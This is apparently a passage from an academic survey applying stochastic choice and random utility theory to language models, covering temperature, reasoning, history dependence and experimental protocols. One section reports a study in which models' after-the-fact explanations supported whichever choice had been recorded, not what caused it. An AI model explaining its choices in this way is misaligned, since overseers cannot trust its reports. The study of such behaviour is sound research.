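At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score. The leading option is chosen 100% of the time whether it leads by 0.04 or by 4, so most of the information that the stochastic axioms use is lost. An observer can still test for cycles, or for reversals when the menu grows, but can't detect a small change in the scores unless it changes which option is ahead.

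Answers at a temperature of zero still vary a little. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action that expressed opposing cultural values, and asked each model every question at least 30 times at that temperature. The models' agreement with themselves ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median of about 99.5%. The paper also describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts became identical when the lab used software whose calculations don't depend on how many requests the computer processes together.

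Such repetitions add almost no information about a model's values in general. Thirty answers to each of 225 questions (the data file repeated one scenario) make 6,750 answers, but Didenko and colleagues calculate that a typical model's answers contained only as much information as about 227 independent ones. Adding scenarios would help more than adding repetitions, which would only measure the same answers more precisely.

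They also tested eleven of the models at the temperatures their developers recommend. Neither value scale changed by a statistically significant amount for any model, and the model rankings at the two settings had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

This shows that temperature has little effect on how these models compare on average, but it is weaker evidence about individual choices. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model chooses the first value 80% of the time in one scenario and 20% of the time in another. At temperature 0, the shares are 100% and 0%. The average is 50% at both settings, although each share has moved by 20 points. Testing the logit rule would require comparing the shares scenario by scenario.

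The main experiment also kept the options in a fixed order. Where Didenko and colleagues could classify the options automatically, the option representing the value they were counting came second 91.5% of the time. A model biased toward the second position would therefore score similarly at both temperatures, so the agreement between the settings can't distinguish a stable position bias from stable values.

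### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes a text, sometimes a long one, before it gives its answer. The scores of the final options then depend on that text, which is itself a random draw. If π(r) is the probability of the reasoning text r, the probability of answering x is

P(x) = Σ π(r) P(x | r), with the sum over all possible texts.

This is a mixture of logit rules. Even if every text led to a rule that satisfied IIA, the overall shares could violate it, just as a population of commuters can violate IIA when every commuter satisfies it. Regularity would still hold if each text's rule satisfied it and the probabilities of the texts didn't depend on the menu. But a model usually discusses the options it is given, so those probabilities usually do depend on the menu. If adding a poor third camera makes the model write about picture quality instead of price, the reasoning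 can produce the attraction effect.

Reasoning could also bring a model closer to random expected utility. Suppose 70% of its reasoning texts conclude that safety matters most, 30% conclude that the average payoff does, and the final answer always follows the conclusion. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one needn't change either conclusion, so the share choosing the safe lottery could stay at 70%, as linearity requires. The randomness would then be in the utility function rather than in a separate shock to each answer. This, too, is a deduction, and it holds only if each conclusion has the same probability for both menus.

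The limited evidence doesn't show that reasoning makes preferences more stable. Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The position bias became stronger in all four, and in one it switched direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus for the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 points, which would raise the first position's share of choices between equally good portfolios from 54% to 93%. The effect of returns on the scores also grew, but by less than the position bias did.

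Didenko and colleagues found more agreement between answers given with and without reasoning, with five models giving the same answer in 90% to 97% of cases. A statistical classifier also predicted the final choice from the reasoning text with 85% accuracy. The options were again in a fixed order, so a shared preference for one position could account for some of the agreement.

Agreement between short and long answers may be lower when the long answers do more than explain a choice. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared two rankings of models' values, one inferred from short decisions in everyday dilemmas and the other from the order of arguments in long responses. In five families of small models, the two rankings correlated only weakly. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks.

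Reasoning may also make a model less predictable at temperature zero, because a small numerical difference early in the text can change all the text after it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models the same graduate economics problems five times at this setting. On average, a model's answer changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five calls. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat a wrong answer, while reasoning models were more likely to switch between answers. These problems have correct solutions, so the result concerns the stability of answers, not preferences.

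Some services don't let users change a reasoning model's temperature, or accept a setting and ignore it. A comparison between two settings may then compare the same condition with itself, so finding no difference isn't evidence of robustness. Buchanan and Foster point out that, when the temperature is unknown, an observer can infer only the ratio of the score scale to the temperature from the model's choices. The observer can still estimate how the model trades risk against return, but can't tell whether its answers are close to an even split because its score gaps are small or because the temperature is high.

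For a model that answers immediately, an experimenter can check that the temperature setting works by doubling it. This should halve the logarithm of the odds, so a share of 88.1% should fall to 73.1%. The check doesn't work for a reasoning model, because a higher temperature also affects the reasoning it writes before answering, and the share of each answer could rise, fall or stay the same. An experimenter can still compare menus at one fixed setting by treating each complete call, including the reasoning, as a single draw.

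## Sequences in which earlier choices change later ones

DREU and DRUM leave out consumption dependence, in which an earlier choice changes a later one through habit, a desire for variety, or experimentation. Heckman (1981) called this true state dependence, to distinguish it from persistent differences between people.

### Habit and persistent taste

The brand-choice model in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) includes both. On each shopping trip, household i buys the brand j with the highest value of

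αᵢ(j) + βⱼ·1[bought j last time] + ε(j),

where the bracket is 1 if the household bought j on its last trip and 0 otherwise. Here αᵢ(j) is the household's constant taste for the brand, βⱼ is the extra utility from buying the same brand again, and ε(j) is a new shock on each trip. A positive β represents habit, and a negative one would represent variety-seeking. If a household likes two brands equally and β is 1 for both, logit shocks with a noise scale of 1 make it repeat its last purchase 73% of the time.

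Experimentation fits this equation less well, because its effect depends on what the household learns. Suppose a shopper thinks x is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and knows y is worth 6. If she considers only today's purchase, she buys y. If a shop gives her x for free, she has a 50% chance of learning that it is worth 10 and buying it from then on. Among such shoppers, the free sample raises x's share of later purchases from 0% to 50%, although nobody's underlying taste has changed.

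Researchers can also conclude that an earlier choice changed a later one when it did not. Frick and colleagues point to a dispute about experiments on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In one design, a subject who seems to like three options equally chooses x over y, and then chooses between y and z. If most subjects choose z, researchers may conclude that rejecting y made them like it less. Chen (2008) objected that the first choice reveals something about the subject's ranking. If all six rankings are equally likely, choosing x over y leaves x > y > z, x > z > y and z > x > y. Two of these three put z above y, so 67% of subjects should choose z even if the first choice changed nothing.

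Brand loyalty raises the same problem. Frick and colleagues study tastes that follow a Markov chain, where tomorrow's taste depends only on today's. They ask when people who chose an option last time are always at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose something else, provided the new menu adds no options. For a stationary chain whose possible utilities satisfy a technical condition, this pattern holds only when each person keeps their current utility with some fixed probability and otherwise draws a new one from the long-run distribution.

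For example, suppose 80% of shoppers prefer x to y, and each week a shopper keeps her taste with probability 0.5 and otherwise draws a new one, with an 80% chance of preferring x. Buyers of x then repeat their purchase 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), and buyers of y 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). As with the voters, habit could produce the same figures, if every shopper copied her last purchase half the time and otherwise chose x with probability 0.8. Stocking only x in the first week would again separate the two explanations, because x's share in the second week would be 80% with persistent tastes and 90% with habit.

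Frick and colleagues allow for true state dependence by adding the prize from each past lottery to the history. If people choose the same ticket, and 75% of those who win x later choose x but only 65% of those who win y do, the difference of ten percentage points measures the effect of consuming x rather than y. They also characterise generalisations of DREU, BEU and BEB in which the history includes prizes and past consumption can affect utility.

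### When the next ranking depends on the last choice

Turansick (2024), in *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, provides a similar extension for finite menus without lotteries. In period 1, each person has a ranking ≻, drawn from a distribution ν, and chooses the best option on the menu. Her choice x and her ranking ≻ then determine the probability t(≻′ | x, ≻) of each possible ranking ≻′ in period 2. The share of people who choose x from A and then y from B is

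P(x, y; A, B) = Σ Σ ν(≻) t(≻′ | x, ≻),

where the sums run over all rankings ≻ that put x first in A and all rankings ≻′ that put y first in B. DRUM is the special case in which t doesn't depend on x. Turansick uses the term "state dependence" for the influence of circumstances outside the agent's control, which is not what Heckman meant by it.

If the observer sees every menu, a two-period panel fits this model exactly when it satisfies the joint Block–Marschak inequalities and half of stability of marginals, which is that first-period choice shares don't depend on the second-period menu. The model doesn't require the other half, that overall second-period shares don't depend on the first-period menu. With three options, adding that half gives Li's conditions for DRUM. So if a three-option panel fits Turansick's model but not DRUM, the earlier menu must change the overall shares in the later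 period, as in the shop that stocks only x.

By contrast, contraction history independence also holds in Turansick's model, because this condition compares people who have the same rankings and have all chosen x. As with Alice and Barbara, a violation would therefore suggest something other than habit.

Turansick also considers a population in which later choices depend on the last choice but not otherwise on the earlier ranking. Such a population must satisfy choice set independence, meaning that people who chose x behave the same way later, whatever menu they chose it from. If 80% of customers buy x at one store and 50% buy it at another with more brands, both groups of buyers must still buy it again at the same rate. DRUM doesn't require this, because the 50% may be the most devoted buyers of x.

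People may anticipate the effects of their choices. A shopper who expects to get hooked on x might avoid it if she knew the shop wouldn't have it next week. Her first choice would then depend on the later menu and could violate the part of stability that Turansick keeps. He proves that if first choices don't depend on later menus, choices by people who plan ahead and by people who don't are observationally equivalent. To detect such planning, an observer has to announce the later menu in advance and vary it.

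Both the brand-choice equation and Turansick's two-period model consider only the most recent choice. Habits usually build up more slowly. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes them by a stock z that consumption c gradually changes:

zₜ₊₁ = αzₜ + (1 − α)cₜ.

If α is 0.9, today's consumption makes up 10% of tomorrow's stock, and that weight takes about seven more periods to halve. An experiment that varies only the previous menu would miss most of the habit's effect.

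### Preferences that respond to the public record

Choices may also affect preferences indirectly, through what they lead others to believe. In the August 2026 paper *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, each agent has a private state, and observers can infer how these states are distributed from a public record of behaviour or prices. The inferred distribution then enters the agents' utilities or affects how their private states change. In the paper's example, investors watch aggregate trading, infer the general mood and adjust their own attitude to a risky asset.

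Suppose that in a simplified market, 60% of investors are optimists, who always buy the risky asset, and the rest buy it only if the public record suggests that most investors are optimists. If the record correctly suggests 60%, everyone buys. If an experimenter could show the same investors a record suggesting 40%, only the optimists would buy. In a model where utilities evolve independently of the record, changing the record should not affect who buys.

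The paper proves that its model reduces to dynamic random utility if and only if, with probability one, changing the inferred distribution affects neither current rankings nor the later distribution of private states. It concludes that no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the choices when either effect exists. Both results assume that the available menus vary enough to reveal any such effect.

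The impossibility result needs more than ordinary market data, because detecting the effect requires changing the inferred distribution while keeping the actual one fixed, and the two are the same along the path that occurs. In the example, the ordinary record shows only that everyone buys, which fits a population with a fixed liking for the risky asset. The claim that dynamic random utility can't represent such feedback therefore applies to a set of choices that includes these counterfactual comparisons, which would have to come from an experiment.

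### Three ways to ask a language model twice

When an experimenter asks a fixed language model each question in a separate call, earlier questions and answers don't affect the probabilities of later answers. Contraction history independence and stability of marginals then hold by construction, so passing a test of them would provide no evidence about the model's preferences.

If both questions are asked in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second and can change the scores. Before that answer, the model has no hidden choice or passing mood for it to reveal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows this with a game in which the experimenters told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. All runs that reached this stage had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so no run had a secret choice of its own.

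Any difference between such runs at the second question must therefore come from the text written in between. With people, researchers must separate true state dependence from persistent differences between individuals, but these runs have no persistent differences. Reasoning models are an exception if the service keeps their reasoning in the conversation and hides it from the observer. A run whose hidden reasoning stressed safety might choose the safe lottery both times because of that reasoning, so the first choice would be evidence about the hidden text.

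The experimenter can also create persistent differences deliberately. She could draw one of two personas at random for each sequence and include it in every prompt, without telling the analyst which one she drew. Suppose the cautious persona chooses x over y 90% of the time and the bold one 10% of the time, and each question is a separate call. As with the two types of voter, x is chosen on the next question 82% of the time after a choice of x and 18% of the time after a choice of y. The first answer has no effect on the second, but it is evidence of which persona was drawn, just as past choices are evidence of a persistent type in DREU. If each persona has fixed scores for the options, the panel also fits DRUM.

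If the prompt contains both the persona and the earlier answers, either can cause history dependence. Choice shares alone can't show how much each contributes.

### A test with inserted choices

An experimenter testing a language model can write the earlier answer into the conversation. This lets her assign past choices at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments. In the following protocol, the first question offers {x, y}, {x, y, z} or only x, and the second always offers {x, y}. She randomises the labels and order of the options separately for each question, and either samples the first answer from the model or inserts one.

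| Comparison of x's later share | What differs | What a gap indicates |
|---|---|---|
| After a sampled x and an inserted x, both from {x, y} | Whether the model itself picked x | A hidden persona or hidden reasoning |
| After an inserted x and an inserted y, both from {x, y} | The recorded choice | An effect of the past choice |
| After an inserted x from {x, y} and from {x, y, z} | The options passed over | An effect of having seen z |
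| After all sampled answers to {x, y} and after a menu with only x | The first menu | A failure of stability of marginals |

If past answers have no effect, then with the two personas x makes up 82% of later choices after a sampled x but 50% after an inserted x, because inserting x gives no information about the persona. If x instead makes up 60% of later choices after an inserted x and 40% after an inserted y, the recorded choice itself causes the 20-point difference.

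If the model would almost never have chosen the inserted answer y, the transcript is unusual, and the model's reaction to it may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary conversations. It is safer to insert answers that the model chooses reasonably often.

Suppose the experimenter samples 1,000 sequences starting with each of two menus, {x, y} and {x, y, z}, and the model chooses x first in 800 sequences from each. After the smaller menu, it repeats x in 720 of the 800 cases, or 90%. After the larger one, it repeats x in 560, or 70%. This difference violates contraction history independence, and neither DRUM nor Turansick's model can fit it. About 60 sequences beginning with x for each first menu are enough to detect a gap this large.

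In practice, adding z will usually reduce x's share at least slightly. The experimenter can then compare whole choice paths, as with the milk buyers. Adding an option should never make a path more common, but the path from x to y makes up 8% of sequences with the shorter menu and 24% with the longer one. If 30% of the sequences that begin with x still switched to y, x's share of first choices would have to fall from 80% to below 27% to remove this violation.

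Repeating the comparison with an inserted x helps to find the cause. If the gap remains, something in the longer first question is changing the later scores. That could be z itself or just the extra text, so a further control should replace z with a neutral sentence of similar length. If the gap disappears, z affected which personas chose x. It may have made one persona more likely to choose x and another less likely, leaving the total at 80%. The first persona would then violate regularity, although the violation would not be visible in the overall share.

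### Commitment and changes of mind

In experiments where models see their own earlier answers, the effects range from near-perfect repetition to frequent reversal. For the game with ten options in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the experimenters let the sampler pick an option and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of the continuations. When they instead stated in the prompt that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

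An effect this strong would violate stability of marginals if it persisted when the first menu changed. Suppose the model initially picks each of the ten options equally often. If the first menu contained only five of them, each of those five would later be picked about 20% of the time instead of 10%. But a game about a secret choice gives the model a reason to name the same option again, so the result is evidence of commitment to a recorded answer rather than a new preference for it.

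The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on the model's own account of its choices. The model's explanations supported whichever choice had already appeared. When the experimenters had supplied a choice and a reason beforehand, the model recovered that reason. An explanation given afterwards can therefore fit the choice without describing what caused it.

Models differ widely in how often they change a decision after seeing their earlier answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that placed each model's first output in the prompt for a second turn. Across 19 models, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 1% to 85%. The paper suggests that some models may attend more to the new instruction than to the old answer, and that training which rewards improved answers may encourage models to revise.

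A flip rate alone doesn't show that the earlier answer affected the later one. A model that chooses between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p in separate calls will change its answer 2p(1 − p) of the time, or at most 50%. A flip rate of 30% could therefore come from independent draws, or from a model that would have changed its answer more often without the record of its first answer. Independent draws with constant probabilities can't produce a rate of 85% between two options, so if the decisions were binary, either seeing its first answer or being asked again made the model with the highest rate switch. Distinguishing these explanations requires inserting each possible first answer and comparing the answers that follow.

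### Alternation and quotas in repeated choices

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on longer sequences. The study has two parts, a game of matching pennies and a task in which the prompt states the probability of each action. It tested six models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In the game, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the column player, who chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. If they play Top and Left, the row player earns k times a base prize. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because that keeps the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. But when k was 8 and the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases. Human subjects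 in the original experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001) chose Top 96% of the time.

Foster ran each round of the game in a new conversation and told the models that it was a one-time decision, so these results concern single choices. They also show how a hidden type can arise by accident. When k was 2, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the first-listed action as row player in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the model chose Top 50% of the time. If each sequence kept one order throughout, the model would always repeat its first choice. The pooled data would then look like a population split evenly between people who strongly prefer Top and people who strongly prefer Bottom, although only the order of the options differed.

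The second part tests the effect of past choices directly. Each model received an instruction to choose one action with a stated probability and the other action otherwise. It made ten decisions in a row, with a list of its earlier choices or, in the control, without one. When the stated probability was one half, the list changed how often the models chose the action named in the instruction, as follows.

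| Model | Share without the list | Share with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

Five models came close to 50% by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A mixture of agents that each choose independently with a constant probability can't switch more than half the time on average. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five choices of each action, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. Nemotron switched only 41% of the time and often favoured the named action throughout.

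With unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas. When the named action had a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 of the 48. To fill a quota, a model has to use the whole list, so its next choice can't depend only on the previous one. The other four models chose the likelier action almost every time, even with the list. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely action 5 times in 960 decisions. Following the instructions exactly would have given about 166.

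Because the list was the only difference from the control, this is good evidence of true state dependence. It isn't good evidence of a taste for variety, since the models were probably responding to an instruction about frequencies. It also doesn't refute DRUM, because the menu had the same two actions every time, and a random process of utilities can reproduce any behaviour on a single menu path, including strict alternation.

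Stability of marginals requires the later share of x to be the same whatever the earlier menu was, so changing that menu could refute it. Suppose a model switches from its earlier choice 90% of the time, even when that choice was the only option. Its later share of x would be 10% after a menu with only x, 90% after a menu with only y, and 50% after a free choice that split evenly between the two.

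Foster also gave the models a tool that returns random numbers. With it, their average error across the nine stated probabilities fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. The models used the tool in separate conversations, so these figures don't show whether the tool would also stop them from alternating when they can see their earlier choices.

### Records that also contain results

In many practical uses, a model sees its earlier choices and their outcomes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies agents that choose which candidates to test next. The researchers removed the record of tested candidates from the prompt but left the agent a statistical tool it could still use to learn from the data.

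The agent tended to stay close to candidates it had already tested when the record was in the prompt. Without the record, it chose candidates about as uncertain as those chosen by a Thompson sampler, a standard method that draws one possible state of the world from its current beliefs and picks the best option for that state. In that condition, the agent's stated intention to explore also matched more closely how much its choices revealed. The effect on performance was mixed, because staying close to known candidates may help on some data sets and hurt on others.

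This is strong evidence that the record affects later choices, but it doesn't separate the effect of having chosen a candidate from the effect of seeing its result. An experimenter could separate them by presenting the same results as another laboratory's work. If the agent still stayed close to the tested candidates, the data would be enough to explain its behaviour.

None of these comparisons directly tests contraction history independence or stability of marginals. They vary whether an earlier answer is in the prompt, or which answer it is, whereas the axioms concern the menu from which the model chose it. Foster's task could test the axioms directly with a small change. Each entry in the list of past choices would also name the options that were available, and some of those menus would include a third action that the list never shows the model choosing.
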